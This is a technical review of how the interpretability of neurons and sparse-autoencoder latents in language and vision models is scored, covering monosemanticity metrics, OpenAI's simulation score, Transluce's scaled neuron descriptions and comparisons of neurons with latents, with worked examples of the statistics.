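*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) traces this problem to the geometry of the encoders. Some encoders give nearly all images vectors that point in roughly the same direction. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another image-and-text model), and 0.07 for DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP, then BLIP2, then DINOv3, whichever model the SAEs were trained on.

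Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs no outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it, where a latent counts as active if it exceeds its own average activation on the training data. Two images with sets A and B have the similarity

T(A, B) = |A∩B| ÷ (|A∩B| + α|A∖B| + β|B∖A|)

Here |A∩B| is the number of latents the two images share, and |A∖B| is the number active only on the first. The formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that people judge similarity by weighing shared features against distinctive ones. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes T equal to the intersection over union of the two sets. A latent's score is the average of T over up to 1,000 random pairs of the images that activate it.

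The assumption is that a concept tends to appear in a consistent setting. For example, a latent for birds' wings will often be active with latents for beaks and feathers. Suppose one image of a bird activates the latents wing, beak, feather and sky, and another activates wing, beak, feather and branch. They share three of the five latents active in either image, so their similarity is 3/5. An aeroplane that activates wing, metal and runway has a similarity of only 1/6 to either bird. If these are the only three images that activate the wing latent, its score is about 0.31, although most people would accept "wing" as a single concept.

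The score also depends on how many latents can be active at once. All the images being compared activate the latent being scored, so they have at least that one in common. If each image activates 10 latents, two images with nothing else in common have a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. If each activates 64, the similarity is less than 0.01. In one type of SAE, Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores when only 10 latents could be active than when 32 or 64 could. They take this as a sign of more monosemantic latents, but some of the difference may be due to this arithmetic.

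The Tversky score ranks latents much as the MonoSemanticity score does when the encoder is DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing latents. They trained a simple classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents it relied on most for a given class, and measured how much its accuracy on that class fell. With four latents removed, the drop in accuracy for SAEs trained on CLIP correlated at 0.86 with their average Tversky scores and at 0.65 with their average MonoSemanticity scores. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, the MonoSemanticity score predicted the drop better. None of these tests compares the Tversky score with human judgments, so there is less reason to think that it matches what people mean by a single concept.

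### Example embedding scoring

Paulo and Belrose developed a similarity measure for text alongside intruder detection, mainly because it is much cheaper to run. It uses an embedding model to compare texts, with the active tokens marked in each. For a new text q, it takes the difference between two averages:

Δ(q) = (average similarity of q to texts that activate the latent) − (average similarity of q to texts that don't)

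The latent's score is the probability that Δ is higher for a random new text that activates the latent than for a random new text that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two kinds of text gives 1. An embedding model that gives all texts rather high similarity can inflate the MonoSemanticity score, but it doesn't inflate this one because Δ is a difference.

The measure assumes that texts that activate the same latent lie closer to each other than to other texts. Ready-made embedding models measured this closeness poorly. In the 2025 preprint of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose used a small model with 22 million parameters, and its scores correlated with human intruder-detection scores at only 0.48. For a larger ready-made model in the 2026 version, the correlation was 0.42. They suspect that the models don't interpret the marks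 around the active tokens correctly, and so compare the general content of the texts instead.

Paulo and Belrose then trained the larger model further on examples from about 300 latents of a different network, and the correlation rose to 0.78. This is similar to the 0.75 they report for intruder detection by a language model in the same comparison. However, they chose those latents for their high scores on fuzzing and detection, two tests that rely on written explanations. The embedding model may therefore have learned to recognise concepts that language models find easy to describe, a bias that intruder detection was meant to avoid.

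### Broad and abstract concepts

A broad concept can be coherent even if the inputs it covers have little in common. Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. The SAE had five levels of latents, sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. The average MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.06 for the three latents at the first level to 0.24 at the last, where the latents were more specialised. A latent that responded to all plants and nothing else would score low because its images would range from moss to oak trees, even though many people would call it monosemantic.

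Very narrow latents get the highest MonoSemanticity scores. The top score in each of the largest SAEs was 1.00, which is possible only if the encoder's embeddings of the latent's activating images are almost identical. Such a latent may respond to several copies of the same picture. Choosing an SAE by its best MonoSemanticity score therefore tends to favor larger SAEs and narrower concepts.

Averaging also hides the difference between one broad concept and two narrow ones. For example, a unit might respond equally to parrots and rulers, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them. Over many images, about half the pairs come from the same group, so the score is about 0.45. A unit with one broad concept gets the same score if every pair of its images has a similarity of 0.45. The individual similarities would distinguish the two units, because only the first unit's images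 form two clusters.

Similarity measures based on embeddings can miss abstract concepts, because inputs can share a concept without sharing a subject. In OpenAI's neuron puzzle about phrases like "won't stop", the surrounding texts could be about a car, a marriage or a war. An embedding model that groups texts by subject would place them far apart, but a person who noticed the phrase would easily find an intruder.

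The opposite error is also possible. A latent that responded to both snow and skis could get a high Tversky score because the two tend to occur in the same photographs. People who looked only at its top images might make the same mistake and call it a skiing latent. To check whether it responds to each one separately, they would need to test it on a picture of skis in a shop and one of a snowy street without skis.

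## How language models explain a neuron and score the explanation

OpenAI introduced the simulation score in May 2023. One language model writes a short explanation of a neuron, and another predicts the neuron's activations on new text from that explanation alone. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation score as still the standard way to score explanations of SAE latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses it alongside three newer tests.

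The method uses three models: an explainer, a simulator, and the subject model, whose neurons need explaining. OpenAI's subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

### Writing the explanation

According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, OpenAI then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that contained the highest single activations. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and 20 top ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies a version of this method to SAE latents. It also uses 50,000 excerpts and keeps the top 20 for each latent, but shows GPT-4 only five of those.

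The explainer's prompt lists the excerpts one token per line, with the neuron's activation next to each token. The activations are whole numbers from 0 to 10, scaled so that the strongest is 10. The prompt also includes a few worked examples with other neurons. GPT-4 then writes a short phrase describing what the new neuron responds to.

Five excerpts contain only 320 of the 3.8 million tokens OpenAI collected, so the explainer has no information about the neuron's weaker activations. It also lacks texts that don't activate the neuron, which would help it rule out overly broad explanations.

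### Predicting the activations

The simulator receives the explanation and a text that the explainer hasn't seen, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, again on a scale from 0 to 10. In its instructions, OpenAI tells the simulator that each neuron looks for "some particular thing" in a short document, which amounts to assuming that the neuron is monosemantic.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, including "0", "1" and so on up to "10". OpenAI calculates the simulator's prediction by averaging these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives "0" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "10" a probability of 0.2, the prediction is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. When the simulator is uncertain, averaging gives a prediction between the likely numbers instead of just the most likely one, which here is 0.

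OpenAI's "all at once" method collects the probabilities with one request per text. The prompt lists every token of the text, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. When a language model reads a prompt, it computes at every position how likely each possible next token is. The researchers can therefore look up the probability the simulator gave each number at the positions where "unknown" appears, without the simulator writing anything. Ten texts of 64 tokens take ten requests this way. The more obvious method, sending one request per token, would take 640, and each request would have to repeat the instructions and the worked examples.

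The simulator therefore predicts the neuron's activation on each token without access to the text after it. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so the neuron's actual activation can't depend on later text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) measured the effect of this restriction with a different simulator on 100 neurons. That simulator scored 0.185 when given the whole text and 0.182 when given only the text up to each token.

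A bigger obstacle is that many companies don't let users see their models' probabilities. Lee and colleagues simulated with a version of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's public interface didn't return probabilities for GPT-4, and the 2023 study of SAE latents did the same. The simulator can instead write the numbers out. In OpenAI's version, the model copies the text and adds a number after each token. If it miscopies the text, all its predictions for that text count as 0. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* asks Gemini Flash, a Google model, for a plain list of numbers.

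Simulation is expensive even with the all-at-once method. Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up units and score explanations of them, warned users that scoring one explanation on 20 texts with GPT-4 costs about 30 cents. At that price, scoring one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $92,000.

### The correlation

To compute the score, OpenAI puts the tokens of all the scoring texts into one long list. Let aᵢ be the neuron's real activation on token i, sᵢ the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ their averages over the whole list. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

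ρ = Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √(Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score about 0. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so a simulator that predicts exactly half the right value on every token still scores 1. This is useful because the scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recomputed this correlation from GPT-4's stored predictions for 400 neurons and got the published score every time. Because the correlation is computed over all the texts together, predicting higher activations in the texts where the neuron is more active can raise the score, even if the simulator picks the wrong tokens within them.

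Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI regarded the correlation as a less computationally demanding substitute for putting the predicted activations back into the model and measuring how its output changes. OpenAI also worried that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that makes no sense to people. To check, its researchers asked people to judge explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

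### Half an explanation and a broad explanation

Suppose a neuron responds equally to days of the week and to colours, and the explanation mentions only the days. Take the text "On Monday she painted the red door blue before Friday", and count each word as one token. The neuron's activation is 1 on "Monday", "red", "blue" and "Friday", and 0 on the other six tokens. A simulator that perfectly follows the explanation predicts 1 on "Monday" and "Friday" and 0 on everything else.

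The average activation is 0.4 and the average prediction is 0.2. Two tokens are active and predicted, two are active but not predicted, and six are neither, so the top of the fraction is

2 × (0.6 × 0.8) + 2 × (0.6 × −0.2) + 6 × (−0.4 × −0.2) = 1.2

The squared deviations add up to 2.4 for the activations and 1.6 for the predictions. The score is therefore 1.2 ÷ √(2.4 × 1.6), or 0.61.

Suppose another neuron responds only to days of the week, but its explanation is "days and times of day". In the text "From Monday noon the shop stays shut until Friday midnight", the simulator predicts 1 on four tokens, and the neuron is active on two of them. The activations and predictions are swapped from the first case, but the formula treats them the same way, so the score is again 0.61.

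| Neuron responds to | Explanation | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| days and colours | days | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| days | days and times of day | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |

The first neuron is polysemantic and the second is monosemantic, but the score doesn't distinguish them. The individual predictions would at least show that the simulator missed active tokens for the first neuron and predicted activity on inactive tokens for the second. The correlation combines both kinds of error. If a neuron is rarely active and its activation is always 0 or 1, the correlation is approximately √(precision × recall), so low precision reduces it as much as equally low recall.

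More generally, suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to k equally common concepts and is active on a fraction p of the tokens. An explanation that describes one of the concepts perfectly gets a score of

ρ = √((1 − p) ÷ (k − p))

In the example, k is 2 and p is 0.4, which gives 0.61 again. If the neuron is rarely active, p is close to zero and the score approaches √(1/k), which is about 0.71 for two concepts, 0.58 for three, 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten. The score approaches the same value if the neuron is monosemantic and the explanation is k times too broad.

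So an explanation that misses half of what a neuron responds to can still score about 0.7. The score is higher if the missing concept activates the neuron less strongly, because the correlation depends on the squares of the activations. If colours were as common as days but activated the neuron half as strongly, "days of the week" would score about 0.89.

*NeuronScope* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by giving a neuron several explanations. Language models break the neuron's behaviour down into simple conditions that a test could prove wrong. An embedding model then groups the conditions by meaning, and each group gets its own explanation. For example, the method can separate a neuron's response to descriptions of causes from its response to prepositions. This comes closer to counting meanings than a single score does, although the number of groups will depend on how finely the clustering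 algorithm divides the conditions.

### Choosing the texts for scoring

OpenAI scored explanations on two samples of text. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), random-only scoring uses five random texts, and top-and-random scoring uses five top-activating texts and five random ones.

Random texts are the more natural choice for describing how a unit normally behaves, but most units are rarely active. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, the chance that it is active anywhere in five random texts of 64 tokens is only about 3%. If it is never active in those texts, all its activations are zero and the correlation is undefined. Adding top texts guarantees some nonzero activations to predict. The 2023 study of SAE latents says that random texts would be better if the sample were large enough, but it was limited to 640 tokens per latent.

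Atkinson and Feucht add that the strongest activations are more likely to have a simple explanation. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does, and OpenAI wanted to know how well its method would work if someone solved that problem.

The same explanation can get very different scores on the two samples. Suppose the neuron for days and colours activates at 10 on days and 4 on colours, so all its top texts are about days. If each of the five top texts contains one day and the five random texts contain one colour between them, "days of the week" gets a top-and-random score of about 0.98. In a large random sample where colours are five times as common as days, it scores about 0.75. Colours lower the second score much more because they are far more common relative to days in that sample. Accordingly, OpenAI's own summary says only that a score of 0.8 means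 the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

If both concepts are equally strong, the top-and-random score for the same neuron and explanation depends on which top texts happen to be sampled. About half the top texts will be about days, but a sample of five could easily contain four about days or only one. With one active token in each top text and none in the random texts, "days of the week" scores about 0.89 if four of the texts are about days and 0.45 if only one is. A split at least that uneven happens about a third of the time.

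The random texts are meant to catch explanations that are too broad, but five texts are too few to catch many. OpenAI's researchers found a neuron for "don't stop" and noticed that explanations tended to be too broad. Suppose such a neuron gets the explanation "the word 'stop'". In its top texts, "stop" always comes with a negation, so the explanation predicts the activations correctly. The mistake would show only if one of the random texts contained "stop" without a negation, which is unlikely in 320 tokens of ordinary text.

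In the SAE version, the 2023 study drew its random texts only from those in which the latent's activation varies, which for most latents means texts in which it is active at least once. It skipped any latent with fewer than 20 such texts among the 50,000, so the rarest latents never got a score. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same rules. These rules avoid undefined correlations, but they exclude the texts in which a latent is never active, which are the vast majority. Paulo and colleagues argue that telling these texts apart from the active ones matters more than predicting the exact strength of each activation.

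### Transluce's version

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce changed nearly every part of the procedure. They used their version to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta.

These neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so each neuron gets one description for its most positive examples and another for its most negative ones. For one neuron, the positive examples mention the east coast and the Eastern Sierra, and the negative ones are about places in the Pacific Northwest. A method that looked only at positive activations would have missed the Pacific Northwest examples.

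Choi and colleagues also replaced the explainer's long list of numbers with markers around the most active tokens in the text, an idea that Lee and colleagues had tested earlier. OpenAI's numerical format uses about four times as many tokens as the text alone and breaks up sentences, which makes them hard to read. Lee and colleagues found that prompts in this format averaged 2,338 tokens, compared with 886 for prompts that put brackets around the active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.189 with brackets, and to 0.212 when they listed the active tokens after the text instead. With GPT-4, the scores did not differ significantly. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, and found that highlighting gave better scores than lists.

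The most effective change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. To vary the descriptions, the explainer is given a different selection of 10 to 20 top texts and a different worked example each time. The simulator then scores every description on new texts. For one neuron, the texts included a legal notice in capital letters and some sentences in Russian and Italian. Four of the five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including one about technical information and official documentation. The fifth, which described the neuron as responding to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The neuron would have looked almost impossible to explain if the explainer had written only one of the other four.

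The average score of the best description rises quickly over the first few attempts, then flattens out along a predictable curve. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, and so did showing it more worked examples. Choi and colleagues suspect that both make the descriptions less varied.

Scoring dozens of descriptions per neuron requires a simulator that uses much less compute. OpenAI's method needs a long prompt and a large model, because a small one can't do the task from instructions alone. Choi and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations. The trained model reads a description and a text, and at each token it outputs a number from 0 to 10 where it would normally predict the next word. It needs no instructions, no examples and no "unknown" after each token.

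To train this simulator well, they needed good descriptions, but they needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were good. They solved this in two stages:

1. They trained a first simulator on about 2,100 neurons, using descriptions picked at random from the explainer's attempts.
2. They used it to choose the best description for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

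Choi and colleagues then used the best descriptions to improve the explainer. For 2,000 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each end of the activation range, and they used the simulator to pick the best one. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to write that description directly, which is called distillation. The distilled explainer did as well with 50 attempts as the original did with 150. They used it to describe every neuron in the model, with 25 attempts for each end. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and its descriptions scored slightly higher still.

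Writing and scoring all these descriptions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron for 50 descriptions each. Scoring a single description with GPT-4, by comparison, cost about 30 cents.

The scoring still works much as OpenAI's did, with a pooled correlation over top and random texts, but it uses 20 top texts and only five random ones. This gives the strongest activations even more weight and makes the score depend less on which texts happen to be drawn.

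For comparison, one of the researchers wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons. The researcher saw the same top texts as the explainer and could revise a description after checking its score, making about three attempts per neuron. On texts that neither had used before, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. However, the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, which may account for some of the difference.

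The score also depends heavily on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that had only been given instructions, as in OpenAI's method, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but scores from different simulators can't be compared.

The trained simulator may simply predict activations more accurately. It may also have learned links between certain phrases and certain activations that a human reader wouldn't see, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest training it on predictions that people make from the descriptions. The risk grows when the explainer and the simulator learn from each other. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two such models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One describes a model's activation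 in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from those words.

Better descriptions of the top texts also don't reveal what a neuron does on other texts. When Choi and colleagues used their descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They suggest superposition may be the cause. A description that mentions only the Bible could still get a high score, because the unrelated texts would rarely appear among the 20 strongest examples or the five random ones.

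## How well the neurons of whole models are explained

OpenAI scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300. OpenAI reports that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recomputes the average for 400 of the neurons and reports 0.160.

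A correlation of 0.16 is very low. For a neuron with that score, the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in the activations (0.16² ≈ 0.026). These scores are the more favourable of OpenAI's two kinds, because half the texts are ones that activate the neuron most. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores on random texts alone as less encouraging.

Some of the shortfall comes from the simulator. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* gives GPT-4's explanations of the same 400 neurons to two newer simulators. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, averaged 0.197, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.125. None of the three simulators comes close to predicting a typical neuron well. All three used explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, so the scores don't measure how well a current model would explain these neurons.

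### Depth, model size and the explainer

In GPT-2 XL, explanations of neurons in later layers scored lower. Scores also fell sharply when OpenAI explained neurons in larger models. OpenAI suggests the two trends may be connected, since later layers seem harder to explain.

Later layers aren't always harder to explain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues found that the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. Paulo and colleagues found the lowest scores for SAE latents in the earliest layers and roughly constant scores after that. The studies used different models, units and scores, so it's hard to tell which of these explains the different patterns.

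More capable explainers write better explanations, but the gains are modest. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement in OpenAI's experiments as slow. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations of SAE latents written by three models and a person, and the table gives the median scores. Fuzzing is a yes-or-no test in which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
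| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one, but Claude did no better than the larger Llama on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues note that they had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's score.

Studies disagree on whether people still write better explanations than automated methods do. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones. In the table, human explanations score clearly higher on simulation but not on fuzzing. Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC, the method that summarises phrases, outscored human explanations of directions in BERT. Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions also outscored human ones, but only after their system had made 25 attempts at each. All the explainers in these comparisons date from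 2024 or earlier.

OpenAI also trained models with different activation functions, the nonlinear functions that turn a neuron's weighted sum into its activation, and reports that this raised the scores. So part of the difficulty lies in the neurons rather than the explainer, as one would expect if many neurons are polysemantic.

### Directions that are easier to explain

If a layer represents concepts as directions that don't line up with its neurons, some combinations of neurons should be easier to explain than the neurons are. OpenAI looked for such combinations directly. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure:

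1. Start with a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of the layer's neurons.
2. Have GPT-4 explain the direction and simulate its activations from the explanation.
3. Keep the simulated activations fixed, and adjust the weights so that the direction's real activations correlate better with them.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new direction.

In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons OpenAI had explained scored below 0.718.

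GPT-4 explained and simulated something in layer 10 well, so its limitations at these tasks can't be the only reason for the low score of the neurons there (0.147).

It is weaker evidence that the directions are the layer's real concepts. For fixed predictions, linear regression would find the direction that correlates best with them. Step 3 therefore resembles training a linear probe for whatever concept GPT-4 has named. A probe can succeed for many concepts that the layer carries some information about, whether or not the model uses them. The procedure also selects directions for a high score and then evaluates them by that same score, whereas the neurons were not selected for their scores. The average score of such directions indicates how explainable a direction can be, but not how much of the layer's activity these directions cover.

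### Neurons compared with SAE latents

SAE latents are a fairer comparison because training an SAE doesn't involve explanations. If polysemanticity lowers the neurons' scores, and SAEs separate concepts that the neurons mix, latents should score higher than neurons.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports early results for an MLP layer of the smallest Pythia model, in which SAE latents had higher average top-and-random scores than neurons or random directions. The gap might have arisen because an SAE sets weak activations to zero, which removes noise. To test this explanation, the paper applied a similar cutoff to random directions, but their scores did not noticeably improve.

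The team also tried the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The latents' average top-and-random score was no higher than that of the individual numbers in the list. But when the team scored the top texts and the random texts separately, the latents scored higher on both.

This is possible because the pooled correlation rises when a simulator tells the two groups of texts apart. Some individual units stay high throughout texts that consist largely of numbers. Suppose such a unit alternates between 4 and 6 in its top texts and between −1 and 1 in the random ones. Given the explanation "lists of numbers", the simulator predicts 5 for every token in the top texts and 0 for every token in the random ones. The pooled correlation is 0.93, although the simulator has predicted none of the variation within either group. The simulator can't score this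 well on a latent that responds to particular tokens just by telling the two groups apart.

Later comparisons also favour latents. In the human ratings by Bricken and colleagues, the typical latent scored far higher than the typical neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compares 100 random latents from an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write the explanations and predict activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average and were also more specific by the rubric that rates how well a concept fits activating texts.

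A neuron is active on far more tokens than a latent, so its explanation has more to cover, which could also make the comparison unfair. Paulo and colleagues therefore made the neurons sparser by counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 (or 256) most active on that token. The table gives the median scores on fuzzing and on detection, a similar test that uses whole texts.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
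|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Latents with randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

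The stricter limit raised the neurons' scores a little, but they were still far below the latents' scores. In Llama, the neurons' explanations scored barely better than guessing. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. Most of the latents in the table come from the residual stream, which makes the comparison with MLP neurons less direct, but Llama latents trained on MLP outputs scored almost as high, at 0.79 on both tests.

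Neurons can still help trace how a model works despite their lower scores. In Arora and colleagues' case studies, circuits made of neurons reproduced several findings that other researchers had made using a method related to SAEs. A neuron can help describe a model's computation efficiently even if no short phrase covers everything that activates it.

### Every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions have an average score of 0.61, four times OpenAI's average. That figure covers only the 100 neurons they compared with human descriptions, out of the model's 458,752, but scores are also high across the whole model. The most common scores in each layer are close to 0.5 or above it, whereas in OpenAI's data they are close to 0 in most layers.

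In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the distribution of scores has two peaks. These layers seem to contain one group of neurons that the method explains well and another that it explains badly, so the average score describes neither group well. The human and automatic descriptions also tended to score well on the same neurons. This suggests that some neurons are harder to explain than others, although the same simulator scored both sets of descriptions and may be bad at predicting some neurons.

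Choi and colleagues made several changes that affect the score, so we can't conclude that Llama's neurons are four times as explainable as GPT-2 XL's.

The choice of simulator affects scores more than any other factor measured so far. The same descriptions averaged 0.61 with a simulator trained for the task but only 0.38 with one that wasn't, which accounts for half of the gap with OpenAI's 0.151. The 0.38 still isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's score, because OpenAI used GPT-4 as its simulator.

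Choi and colleagues also kept the best of 25 descriptions for each end of a neuron's range, whereas OpenAI's dataset has one explanation per neuron. A description can get the highest score partly by luck, so they scored the chosen descriptions again on new texts, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. The selection therefore mostly finds better descriptions, and OpenAI's explanations might also have improved if GPT-4 had made 25 attempts at each.

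Describing positive and negative activations separately also makes the task easier, because each description only has to cover one end of the neuron's range. GPT-2's neurons have hardly any negative activations, so OpenAI had less need to separate the two.

The mix of scoring texts differs too, which could raise or lower the average. The larger share of top texts should help descriptions based on such texts. But random texts make up only a fifth of the sample instead of half, so a simulator gains less from merely telling the two groups apart. The subject model and the collection of texts also differ.

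An explanation's score may depend a lot on which texts are used to test it. Paulo and colleagues explained neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of the chat model that Choi and colleagues studied, and their explanations scored barely better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on texts from ten levels of activation, from the weakest to the strongest, and on an equal number of texts that didn't activate the neuron. Choi and colleagues tested mostly on the texts that activated the neuron most strongly. The two results are compatible if many of these neurons activate strongly on texts with a clear theme and more weakly on a confusing mixture.

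### Whether low scores mean several concepts

Polysemanticity probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's low score, even if most neurons are polysemantic and no single phrase can describe them. An explanation that perfectly describes one of a neuron's k equal concepts scores about √(1/k), so a score of 0.16 would require 39 concepts. Unless a typical neuron in GPT-2 XL has dozens of equally strong meanings, errors by the explainer and simulator must account for much of the shortfall.

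An explanation can score poorly because it is too narrow, even when the latent is not polysemantic. In the 2023 Pythia study, GPT-4 explained one latent as responding to the dollar sign, and the explanation scored 0.38. The latent's top texts also included strong activations on the pound and euro signs. Most people would call "currency symbols" a single concept, and the explanation would probably have scored higher if it had used that phrase.

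A more direct test lets the explanation name several concepts and measures how much the score rises. *NeuronScope* reports an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. It sampled the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than most.

After splitting a neuron's behaviour into concepts, the method rewrites each explanation up to five times, with eight candidates each time, and keeps whichever scores best. This raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 5 of Llama, the average rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The number of concepts stayed the same, so the gain came from better wording. Some of it may also be luck, because the method keeps the best of up to 40 candidates. The comparison includes no scores for a single explanation per neuron, so it doesn't show how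 much the extra concepts helped.

The number of concepts is also open to question. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues' method produced a description about the names of particular US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives three explanations for the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These are narrow, medium and broad versions of one idea, so the list gives little reason to count them as three concepts and call the neuron polysemantic.

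*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) compares giving each neuron several descriptions with giving it only one. The method, PRISM, takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, groups them into five clusters using an embedding model, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. A language model then writes new texts that fit each description. The description's score is the probability that the neuron is more active on one of these texts than on an ordinary text, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

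For a sample of neurons in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's single explanations averaged 0.64, while the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85. This gap looks like strong evidence that the single explanations missed something, but Kopf and colleagues also ran a check that gave each neuron descriptions written for other neurons.

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
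| Written for other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Even with the wrong descriptions, the best of five scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's explanations. Taking the best of five raises the score of any neuron, including a monosemantic one, because each description is another chance to find something that happens to activate it. The correct descriptions still did much better than the wrong ones, so they contain real information about the neurons. But their average was only 0.65, almost the same as for OpenAI's explanations. A fair test of the extra concepts would compare PRISM's best description with the best of five single explanations.

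PRISM also produces five descriptions for every neuron, so Kopf and colleagues measure polysemanticity by how similar the five are. One neuron got nearly the same description, "units of time", for almost every cluster, so they count it as monosemantic. Another, which OpenAI had labelled as possibly monosemantic, got descriptions as different as quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an". A co-author rated the clusters for six units without seeing PRISM's descriptions. The ratings agreed well with this measure, but six units and one rater are too few to establish much.

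In the same study, neurons scored higher than SAE latents, unlike in the comparisons above. PRISM's best descriptions averaged 0.71 for Llama's neurons but only 0.57 and 0.54 for two sets of latents. But the latents came from different models, and the score may be biased against latents. The published formula gives no credit when the two activations are equal, so a latent that is zero on both texts counts as a failure rather than a tie. Latents are zero on most texts. This could explain why one set of latents averaged only 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

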